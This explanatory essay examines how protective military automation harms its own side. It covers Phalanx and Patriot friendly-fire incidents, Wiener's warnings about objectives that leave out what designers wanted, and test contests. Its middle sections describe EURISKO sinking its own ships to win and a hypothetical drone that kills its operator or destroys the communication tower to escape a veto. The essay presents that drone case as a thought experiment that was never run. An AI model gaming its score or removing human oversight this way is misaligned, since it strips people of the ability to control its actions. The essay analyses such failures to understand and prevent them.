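# How military automation projects with good aims cause harm their designers did not intend

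## How a defence project meant to protect can harm its own side

Military automation means having a machine sense, decide or use force in place of a person. Armed forces have done this for decades, often for reasons few people would object to. A machine can stop a missile that a sailor would notice too late, and an uncrewed ship can sink without drowning a crew. But some of these machines have killed people on the side using them.

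In October 1989 two US Navy ships, El Paso and Iwo Jima, were exercising in the Atlantic about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. El Paso fired at a target drone with its Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon meant as a ship's last protection against incoming missiles. The gun hit the drone. As the wreck fell towards the sea, the gun's computer classed it as a threat again and the gun resumed firing. Rounds struck the bridge of Iwo Jima, killing the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

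Nobody aboard El Paso wanted to shoot at Iwo Jima, and the gun had done its main job by hitting the drone. How a capable weapon with a sound purpose led to the death of an officer on a friendly ship still has to be explained. Meanwhile, the US military is extending automation well beyond guns of this kind. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, which is due to start work by 1 October 2027.

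### Which tasks the machine does

A weapon crew has to detect an object (sensing), work out what it is and whose it is (identification), choose a target, and fire. An armed force can automate each of these jobs separately. Machines also do two jobs that don't involve shooting. They warn commanders of an attack and advise them on a course of action.

Phalanx does most of this by itself. One radar searches for objects and measures each one's range, bearing, speed, heading and height. The computer then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between lower and upper limits that the operator can adjust. An object that passes these tests becomes a target, and a second, more precise radar takes over at about eight kilometres. At about two kilometres the gun either fires or recommends firing to the operator, depending on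 how the crew has set it. Phalanx does almost nothing to identify the target. It does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange that checks whether an aircraft or ship is friendly, so it treats a friendly object that moves like a missile as a missile.

Those tests are fixed rules written by an engineer, and another engineer can read them and work out in advance what the gun will do with a given track. With learned behaviour, designers collect examples, say thousands of correctly labelled pictures of tanks and lorries, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule or can simply read it off. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, described one consequence in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. A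 few dots or lines on a road sign, too slight for people to notice, can make a self-driving car ignore a stop sign or swerve into oncoming traffic. Fixed rules fail too, but an investigator then has a good chance of finding the line of code that caused the failure.

Weapons also differ in how much a person still does. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop attacks. With a human out of the loop, no one approves or supervises attacks after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, works this last way. It cruises in search of enemy radar signals and dives on the source.

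The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, uses similar terms. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If it is operator-supervised, an operator can step in and end an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

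These labels can obscure how much control a person has. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected and time the shot, so long as the operator makes the selection. A person can therefore be in the loop and know only what the machine shows them about a target. In practice, a person may also have more control than the label suggests. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator made the final call on every target. Events can also leave a person with less control than planned. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks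 in the area, the directive's wording does not settle whether a person selected those targets.

Even Phalanx's classification is disputed. In Scientific American, Sharkey does not class it as fully autonomous because it is local and defensive, does not target people and needs a human to switch it on. Under the directive's definition, a Phalanx on its automatic setting is a supervised autonomous weapon. The directive's definition is more useful for studying accidents because it depends on what the gun does after someone switches it on, which is when people get hurt.

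### What the projects are for

Speed is the benefit of automated defence with the best evidence. In January 2024 the US destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The missile had come within a mile of the ship and was seconds from impact, according to ABC 17 News' *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. In June 2025 the destroyer Thomas Hudner, defending Israel, hit an attack drone with a missile at less than a mile. Its crew then found a second drone behind the first, already too close for missiles. The ship's combat management system selected the deck gun, which hit the drone with its third shot at a few hundred feet, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026).

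People cite the frigate Stark as an example of what can happen without automation. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at it from 11 or 12 miles away, killing 37 of its crew. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said that he had kept the ship's Phalanx gun in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic. But officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*) that the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, and that it reportedly had not. The attack therefore does not prove that automatic fire would have saved the ship, though it does make it hard to tell a captain in dangerous waters to leave the gun on manual.

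Sea Hunter, a US warship that sails without a crew, is meant to keep sailors out of danger. It sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back in January 2019. Israel's Iron Dome is meant to prevent civilian deaths by intercepting rockets and missiles aimed at the country. The Soviet Union built early-warning satellites to avoid a surprise attack, but in 1983 the system's computers misidentified sunlight on clouds as American nuclear missiles.

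American policy exempts some protective weapons from senior review. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives this requirement for operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that the weapons fire at objects and not at people. The exemption is reasonable, and the ordinary testing rules still apply, but it means that some of the weapons whose purpose is easiest to support reach the troops with one less check.

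None of these choices looks reckless on its own. In *The Terminator Scenario*, the journalist Ben Austen drew on dozens of interviews with officers, robot designers and ethicists, and worried that people could lose control of their machines "by way of a thousand well-intentioned decisions, each one seemingly sound".

### From aim to outcome

Several steps separate an aim from its outcome, and different people are usually in charge of each. Somebody sets the aim, and somebody turns it into a written specification of what the system must do. Engineers build a system to meet the specification. A unit then uses the system in weather, terrain and air traffic that the engineers may not have had in mind, and operators supervise it. The outcome depends on all of these steps and on some luck.

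A hypothetical example shows how each link in this chain can fail. An army orders an automatic gun to protect 400 people on a base from mortar shells and attack drones, and its aim remains good throughout.

An army wants an automated gun to protect a base from enemy shells and drones. Its experts specify that the gun should fire at any object flying at 30 to 300 metres per second on a path that ends inside the fence. That includes a friendly helicopter coming in to land at 50 metres per second. This difference between the goal people give a system and the result they want is called a specification gap. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning of it by 1960.

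Suppose the experts notice this and add to the specification that the gun must hold its fire when an aircraft answers the IFF signal. But a programmer has set the software to wait only a tenth of a second for the answer, and the older helicopters in the fleet take longer than that. The gun could therefore fire on those helicopters even though the specification forbids it.

Even if the software is also correct, the army may use the gun in conditions that differ from those it was tested in. Suppose the army tested the gun in a desert with no civilian traffic, then sent it unchanged to a river valley where a farmer sprays crops from a light aircraft. The aircraft has no transponder, the radio that would answer an IFF signal, and some of its descents point straight at the base.

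A soldier can still stop the gun, but she has only four seconds to decide. Because the gun has classified 300 tracks correctly this month and the screen labels this one a rocket, she does not press the stop button.

An automated gun can cause harm even when it works as intended. It may destroy a real mortar shell while the rounds that miss land on a village. A similar accident happened on the US frigate Antrim in February 1983. Its Phalanx gun hit a target drone at close range, as the crew intended, but the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

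Accidents seldom result from a single failure. In June 1996, during the multinational RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US Navy A-6 Intruder with its Phalanx gun while the aircraft was towing a target for it. The gun had either locked on to the aircraft or followed the tow cable up to it. Both aviators escaped without serious injury, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. This was a failure of supervision, but the conditions of use were also at fault, since the exercise put a friendly aircraft in front of a gun that cannot identify one. A specification that required identification friend or foe (IFF) might have saved the aircraft despite both failures.

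### Broken machines and wrong instructions

Only some of these accidents are malfunctions, in which a machine does something its design rules out, though people tend to call them all malfunctions. In September 1982, for example, the Danish frigate Peder Skram launched a live Harpoon anti-ship missile during a manoeuvre, although nobody had activated the launch key. The missile flew 34 kilometres, cut several power lines and exploded among trees near a row of holiday cottages, destroying four, all of them empty. The Danish navy's investigators attributed the launch to a technical fault.

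The gun on El Paso seems to have worked as designed, but its instructions were wrong. A falling drone is still an object moving near the ship, and the tests gave the computer no way to recognise that this one was already disabled. The Department of Defense defines "failure" as the inability of a system "to perform as intended or designed", which covers both a machine that doesn't follow its design and a design that doesn't do what was intended. Testing a machine against its specification will find a loose relay, but it won't find a mistake in the specification, however often the engineers repeat the test.

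The directive also defines an "unintended engagement" as a use of force against someone or something the commander did not mean to attack, whatever the cause. The department aims to reduce such events to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It could hardly demand zero, because any weapon that fires has some chance of hitting the wrong target.

In fiction, the usual explanation is instead that the machine acquires a will of its own. The golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that a rabbi makes to guard his community, runs wild in many versions, and Skynet, the defence network of the Terminator films, turns on mankind. Ultron, in a 2015 Avengers film, starts as a peacekeeping program and ends by trying to exterminate humanity. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015) argues that such films are a poor guide for policy, because machines without any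 hostility had already done serious damage by pursuing simple goals that people gave them. Its examples are mostly computer worms, whose makers often did mean harm, so the argument fits El Paso's gun better than it fits those examples.

### Who gets hurt

The victims fall into three groups. The first is a country's own forces and its allies. Attacking them by mistake is called friendly fire, or fratricide in many military reports. The best-known automated cases happened in 2003, when the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft over Iraq. Casualty statistics generally don't count training accidents as friendly fire, so a death like Kirtley's is left out even though the mechanism is the same.

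Civilians can also be harmed. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. Sometimes the harm is to the state itself, which may lose an ally, face a diplomatic crisis or move closer to a war that its leaders do not want. This kind of harm may involve no deaths, at least at first, as would be the case if the hypothetical gun stood near a border and shot down a neighbour's unmanned patrol aircraft.

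It is useful to distinguish the groups because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Identification friend or foe (IFF) protects friendly helicopters, but it does not help the farmer, whose aircraft cannot reply to an IFF signal, or an officer who has a false missile warning on his screen.

### When an aim counts as good

Almost everyone claims good intentions after an accident, so intent has to be judged by what people wrote beforehand. Here, a project counts as well-intentioned if people recorded before the harm that its purpose was protection. Phalanx clearly qualifies, because the Navy acquired it as a last defence for ships against missiles. Just Security points out that defence contractors will describe a product in whatever terms win the contract, so a buyer's requirement is better evidence of intent than a seller's brochure.

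Many defence projects have stated aims that are only partly protective. Eshelman and Derrick quote a statement in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes its purpose as both preventing strategic surprise against the United States and creating it for the country's adversaries. Vincent reports that the new Autonomous Warfare Command's mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and to "deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". That mission statement doesn't specify whom the drones are meant to protect. The command may well spare crews, and its founders may care about that a great deal, but evidence that they intended it would have to come from another document, written before the first accident.

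## Objectives that leave out what the designers wanted

A machine can't calculate with an aim like "protect the fleet", so someone has to restate it in numbers. For El Paso's gun, the numbers were limits on things like speed and heading. A machine that plans or learns usually works from a score instead, with points for each target destroyed or each hour that a base stays open, and it picks the course of action that scores highest. Anything the designers left out of the score doesn't affect that choice. People tend to leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention, such as keeping the fleet afloat.

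### Wiener's war game

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he drafted an article for The New York Times warning that machines would do what people asked of them, even when people should have asked for something else. The editor rejected it, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*. Wiener later made a much fuller argument in the journal Science. That paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), moves from board games to nuclear war.

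He began with draughts. Nobody had a complete theory of the game, so a program could not follow every line of play to the end. Instead, it weighted several factors that usually help a player, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, added them up for each legal move and played the move with the highest total. A learning program also stopped from time to time to review the record of past games and change the weights to those that best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had written it. That person had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and could not foresee the tactics they produced.

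Wiener also noticed that the draughts programs were clumsy at finishing off an opponent. They used the same weights for the whole game, and weights that suited a crowded board worked poorly once few pieces were left and the task was to close in. The weighted total was only a proxy for winning, and it stopped being a good one when conditions changed.

Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A learning machine needs a long record of examples, but enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first, and the weapons would change before the record was long enough to use. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, as staff officers do, and a war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. If that rule differs from what the country actually wants, Wiener argued, the machine will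 more than likely arrive at a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

Most of Wiener's claim is hard to dispute. Its weak point is "more than likely", because a rule for victory can be wrong without ever changing what the machine does. Wiener did not say how to tell a harmless error from a fatal one.

Wiener's short book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic talisman to wish for £200. Their son's employer pays them exactly that sum after machinery at the factory kills him. Wiener expected learning machines to carry out their goals just as literally. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if it meant exterminating its own side, unless people had written survival into the definition of victory. He doubted that they would, because no one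 had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. The hunger and disease afterwards could only be guessed at, and people who gave the lowest estimates could present themselves as patriots.

In *Machines Smarter than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener warned that a computer with a badly chosen criterion could "win the war technically and destroy everything". He still wanted computers used in military planning, to show commanders the consequences of pushing the button in many circumstances, and above all when not to push it. A person would have to decide which consequences were acceptable.

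### Samuel's reply

The best-known answer came from Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a draughts program that learned from its own games. His reply appeared in Science in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* has an abridged text. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

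Samuel's argument is a good reply to the fear that a computer will develop ambitions. It is a much weaker reply to Wiener's war-game argument, because the machine in that argument also does only what follows from its instructions. A person can put in a rule without knowing what follows from it, just as someone can know all the rules of chess and not know who is winning. When El Paso's gun fired on the falling wreck, that was exactly what Samuel meant by a "subsidiary intention", but nobody in the Navy wanted it to happen.

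Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Pessimists Archive agrees that the prophecies did not come true. That may be fair of Wiener's predictions in general, but it proves little about nuclear war, because he was warning about what would happen if a state gave the decision to a learning machine, and neither superpower is known to have done so.

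AI safety researchers have agreed with Wiener. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, lists him among the first computer scientists to warn of such risks, because he pointed out how difficult it is to align a machine's purpose with what people actually prefer. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

### When an omission starts to matter

Suppose a machine chooses among several policies, where a policy is a plan for what to do in each situation. Let S be the score its designers gave each policy and V the value they actually place on the result. The machine picks the policy with the highest S. The loss from the specification gap is the highest V among the available policies minus the V of the policy the machine picked. If the same policy ranks first on both measures, the loss is zero and the errors in S are harmless, however badly S describes what people want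 in other respects.

Take an army that wants to destroy enemy missile launchers. Policy A destroys 6 launchers and loses no friendly units, while policy B destroys 9 and loses 4. The score gives 10 points for each launcher and ignores losses, so B wins by 90 to 60. Now suppose a friendly unit is really worth w points to the army. Then

V(A) = 60 and V(B) = 90 − 4w.

B is worse than A only if 90 − 4w is less than 60, which means that w must be greater than 7.5.

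If the friendly units are cheap decoy drones worth 5 points each, B is worth 70 and is the better plan, so the designers did no harm by forgetting about losses. If the units are crewed vehicles worth 20 points each, B is worth only 10, and the army loses 50 points of value by following its own score. The formula is the same in both cases, so an army that developed its planner for decoys and later used it for crewed vehicles would make a harmless omission lethal without changing the software.

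Better software can have the same effect. With decoys still worth 5 points each, an improved planner might find a policy C, which the old one had missed, that destroys 10 launchers and loses 12 friendly units.

| Policy | Launchers destroyed | Friendly units lost | Score S | Value V if w = 5 | Value V if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 100 | 40 | −140 |

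The machine picks C because it has the highest score, but C is the worst of the three, even when the units are cheap. The old planner did well partly because it was not good enough to find C. Wiener had already made the same point, that a poor account of human purposes had been fairly harmless in the past only because machines had little ability to act on it.

The obvious fix is to subtract points for losses. The penalty can be far from exact and still produce the right choice. If A and B are the only options and crewed vehicles are scored at 20 points, any penalty above 7.5 points per unit makes the machine choose A. But the penalty covers only the losses that the computer records. If the software counts a vehicle as lost when its radio reports damage, a plan that destroys the radios early will be penalized for fewer losses than it causes.

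People can also disagree about w itself. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes an estimate by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, that a nuclear war would kill 40 to 80 million American civilians and that, with proper preparation, the survivors could soon rebuild the economy. Kahn also reported that most Americans would regard 10 to 60 million casualties as acceptable in an all-out nuclear war. His opponents, many of them scientists, thought any such discussion insane. A computer using Kahn's figures would have included the deaths in its objective, but its scores would still have horrified many of the Americans it was defending.

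### Winning by the rules

The closest thing to a test of Wiener's argument was a hobby tournament. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on EURISKO, a program that searched for new ideas using rules of thumb, some of them for changing its other rules. Lenat (1983) reports results in eight fields, including number theory and the design of three-dimensional computer chips and naval fleets.

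On the July 4 weekend of 1981, players of a science-fiction war game called Traveller met in San Mateo, California, to choose a national champion. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), each player had to use hundreds of pages of design rules to build an imaginary fleet that would defeat all the others on a budget of one trillion credits. Lenat won with a fleet that EURISKO had helped him design. It had 96 ships, 75 of them of a single class, and relied on large numbers of lightly armoured vessels that stayed still and carried many small weapons.

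The organisers rewrote the rules extensively for 1982, and EURISKO won again with much the same approach. This time the program had found that the rules allowed a player to destroy his own ships. A crippled ship slowed the fleet, so destroying it improved the fleet. The organisers announced that they would abolish the championship if EURISKO won a third time, and Lenat withdrew the program.

Lenat wanted to win and his program won, so for him there was no specification gap. The gap was between the rules and the sort of battle the organisers had hoped to see. In the terms of the launcher example, the organisers had set w at zero or below for a damaged ship, presumably without noticing, because the crews were imaginary. A navy that used those rules to train a real fleet planner would have got a machine that sank its own damaged ships with everyone aboard, which is uncomfortably close to what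 Wiener had described 22 years earlier. The victories also brought Lenat to the attention of DARPA, which paid for much of his later work.

DARPA ran its own contest in 2020, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other in gun duels. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks. American pilots are not allowed to practise these against each other because two fighters nose to nose can easily collide. The simulation had no such rule, and a collision in it would have killed nobody. The program also received the other aircraft's exact position, which a real fighter's sensors would not provide.

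Whether this counts as a specification gap depends on where the program flies next. The training rules exist to keep pilots alive in practice. In a war, a commander might well accept the risk of a collision, especially for an aircraft with nobody in it, which would make the head-on attack a good tactic that humans had little chance to rehearse. In an exercise against a human pilot, the same attack could be fatal. The simulation's scoring did not distinguish between the two settings, so the program had no incentive to behave differently in them.

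The two contests are good evidence that a search for the highest score will exploit whatever the rules fail to forbid. Because neither involved a real weapon, they provide almost no evidence of how often this would happen in a fielded system or how much damage it would do. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly hold that a badly specified objective can cause serious harm without any malice in the machine, but that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe does not establish the other steps.

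### The drone that attacked its operator

The most famous military example of a specification gap is a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of testing AI for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that the Air Force was training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles. In his account, a human operator made the final decision on each attack and sometimes refused permission. But the drone "got its points by killing that threat", Hamilton said, so it killed the operator. When its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

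Newspapers around the world picked up the story at the beginning of June. Within about a day, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that the service had run no such simulation, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because he thought the outcome was plausible anyway. *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, an article in the national security newsletter Forever Wars, prints the correction in full.

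The story is therefore not evidence that any machine has done this, but it is a good illustration because the arithmetic works. Suppose the drone finds ten launchers, worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids four of the attacks. Obedience earns 60 points. If the operator's death removes the veto, killing him earns 100. The designers can make obedience the better option again by subtracting more than 40 points for an attack on the operator. But destroying the tower also removes the veto and carries no penalty, so it still earns 100. The penalty blocks one way to get the extra points, but the score still leaves out the purpose of the veto.

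The example also depends on an assumption that much of the commentary missed, which is that Hamilton's drone may fire unless someone tells it not to, or that its software treats a dead radio link as permission. If the drone could fire only after the operator had said yes, killing the operator or destroying the tower would badly hurt its score, because no more approvals would arrive. Forever Wars concluded that requiring a person's approval is only "window dressing" if the machine can get rid of that person. That is true, but engineers decide whether the machine can. If they had barred it from firing without approval, the drone would have gained nothing by these attacks. That rule would also make the drone useless whenever the enemy jammed its radio, so an armed force might be tempted to do without it.

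A drone could learn such a trick in training only if the simulation also included the operator and the tower as things a missile can hit. Many simulations would leave them out. The drone then could not learn to attack them, but the engineers could not find out what it would do if it had the chance.

### Would the engineers notice?

Many engineers would reply that testing is meant to catch such faults. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Ghent University, made this argument a few weeks after the drone story in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023). He argued that even if the simulation had been real, the result would have been useful because the fault would have appeared on a computer, where it could hurt nobody, and the drone would have failed the review that the Department of Defense requires of autonomous weapons. The designers would then have fixed the fault or,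 if they couldn't, decided whether to abandon the project.

The contests partly support his view. The Traveller organisers saw what was wrong with EURISKO's fleet as soon as it won, and anyone watching the AlphaDogfight Trials could see the head-on attacks. A competent tester would also catch Policy B, provided that the simulation prints a list of losses. Large gaps of this kind are probably the easiest to catch when the simulation represents the harm. But the Traveller organisers still left a loophole when they revised the rules, even though they had a year and knew that a program would be searching for one.

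Armed forces want machines that surprise them, so surprise alone is a weak warning sign. Wood cites two benchmarks proposed by Andrew Hill and Colonel Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College. In one, testers give a robotic system a job for which it is badly equipped and let it look for new ways to fight. The other tests whether it can depart from its orders when doing so serves a larger aim. Wood accepts that a drone that attacks its operator has failed, but he sees its behaviour as a step towards the inventiveness that these benchmarks reward. If he is right, testers can't reject a tactic just because they didn't expect it. Someone has to judge whether a commander would want each new tactic, and that judgement depends on V, which nobody has managed to write down in full.

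Even good testing can miss rare failures. If a weapon does something disastrous in one engagement out of 1,000, the chance that it will behave perfectly in 1,000 independent trials is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. This assumes that the trials resemble real use. The Navy had been putting guns of El Paso's type on its ships since 1980, and shooting at target drones was a routine exercise. The gap in the gun's instructions came to light in 1989, when a wrecked drone happened to fall with another ship in the line of fire.

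Wiener had anticipated part of this debate. He accepted that engineers who understood a danger could make a device fail safely, such as a pump that empties itself instead of bursting, but he thought this method was of very little use against a danger that nobody had recognised. In a passage about machine translation, he suggested using human judgement. No one could write down a complete rule for a good translation, so he proposed that an expert translator should judge the machine's work and teach it, as a schoolteacher would. The military equivalent would be to show the results of simulated battles to officers who had never seen the score and ask whether they would accept them. This would catch policy B, but it would not help with a village that the simulation left out. It would also be slow, which matters because Wiener feared that people would understand a fast machine too late to stop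 it.

Wood also argues that fear of a public outcry could lead a manufacturer to hide a fault. In February 2007 six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line, taking down navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. The aircraft got home and the software was soon repaired. If the manufacturer had known about the fault and expected an outcry, it could have said nothing and kept the aircraft away from the date line until they had to cross it in a war. Similarly, the developers of Hamilton's imaginary drone could get it through every test by using an operator who never refuses a target.

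## Defensive weapons that take their own forces for the enemy

Even with a flawless objective, an air-defence weapon has to identify enemy aircraft and missiles from only a few measurements. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft twice in 11 days. They shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that were returning from missions, killing three airmen.

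### From radar echo to target

A radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and a computer joins the positions into a track, a record of how the object moves. Patriot's computer compares the track's speed, range, height and angle of descent with stored criteria for different threats, according to The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army article. The operators see the computer's classification as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A jet that the computer has misclassified as a missile therefore looks the same to them as a real missile.

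A defensive system can tell some threats from aircraft fairly well by how they move. A ballistic missile climbs steeply and usually comes down faster than a jet can fly. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own signal, is harder to tell from a jet because it can fly at speeds and heights that jets also use. A jet landing near a radar may even point straight at it.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is meant to settle such cases. A correct coded reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft is also silent if its transponder has failed or the battery has the wrong codes. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had "performed very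 poorly" in the war. Mode 4 had also done poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

A battery that detected a jet only a minute ago can get help identifying it from other radars, such as an airborne radar that has followed the jet all the way from its target. This works only if a data link carries the information to the battery and the battery's computer matches the two tracks correctly. The Defense Science Board wrote that the links and the ability to match tracks were "simply not there", although people tend to assume that this happens routinely. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

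Patriot's firing mode determines what happens if nobody acts. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator tells it to, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war almost any risk of a mistaken shot would have been acceptable. Patriot inherited Safeguard's logic but operates much lower, among friendly aircraft. Hawley calls this logic "brittle", meaning that it works badly in unusual or ambiguous cases.

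### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of two aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent at about 18,000 feet, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

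The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the eight contributory factors that the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide and were "very broad". The Tornado met them as soon as it started to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. As with El Paso's gun, the computer followed its instructions, which were wrong for the place where the Army used them.

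Both the aircraft and the battery had IFF problems. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show, so the crew had no reason to use the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes. The board counted the missing codes as a factor, although having them would not have saved this aircraft if a power failure had disabled its whole transponder.

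The battery's crew also could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The board thought that with a better picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

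Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds, without saying when that period begins. The board's figure deserves the most weight because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

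The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training makes sense against a real anti-radiation missile, since a crew that waits too long to fire may not survive.

American investigators were more forgiving. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, disciplined nobody and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. But transponders sometimes fail, and a defence that depends on every friendly aircraft having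 a working one will eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their computers in automatic mode but leave their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was flying an F/A-18 through the Karbala area of central Iraq on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, he had named avoiding American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

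CENTCOM published a summary of its findings 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front line, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident" in the others. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

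Hawley gives a different account of the launch. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer meant only to prepare, but either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. With the precaution in place, the order caused a launcher to fire as soon as it was ready.

These accounts may describe the same order, because Hawley says it amounted to a command to fire, but the difference matters for judging the officer. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the engagement after launch, which Hawley thought unwarranted and influenced by hindsight. CENTCOM decided against disciplinary action, although its investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

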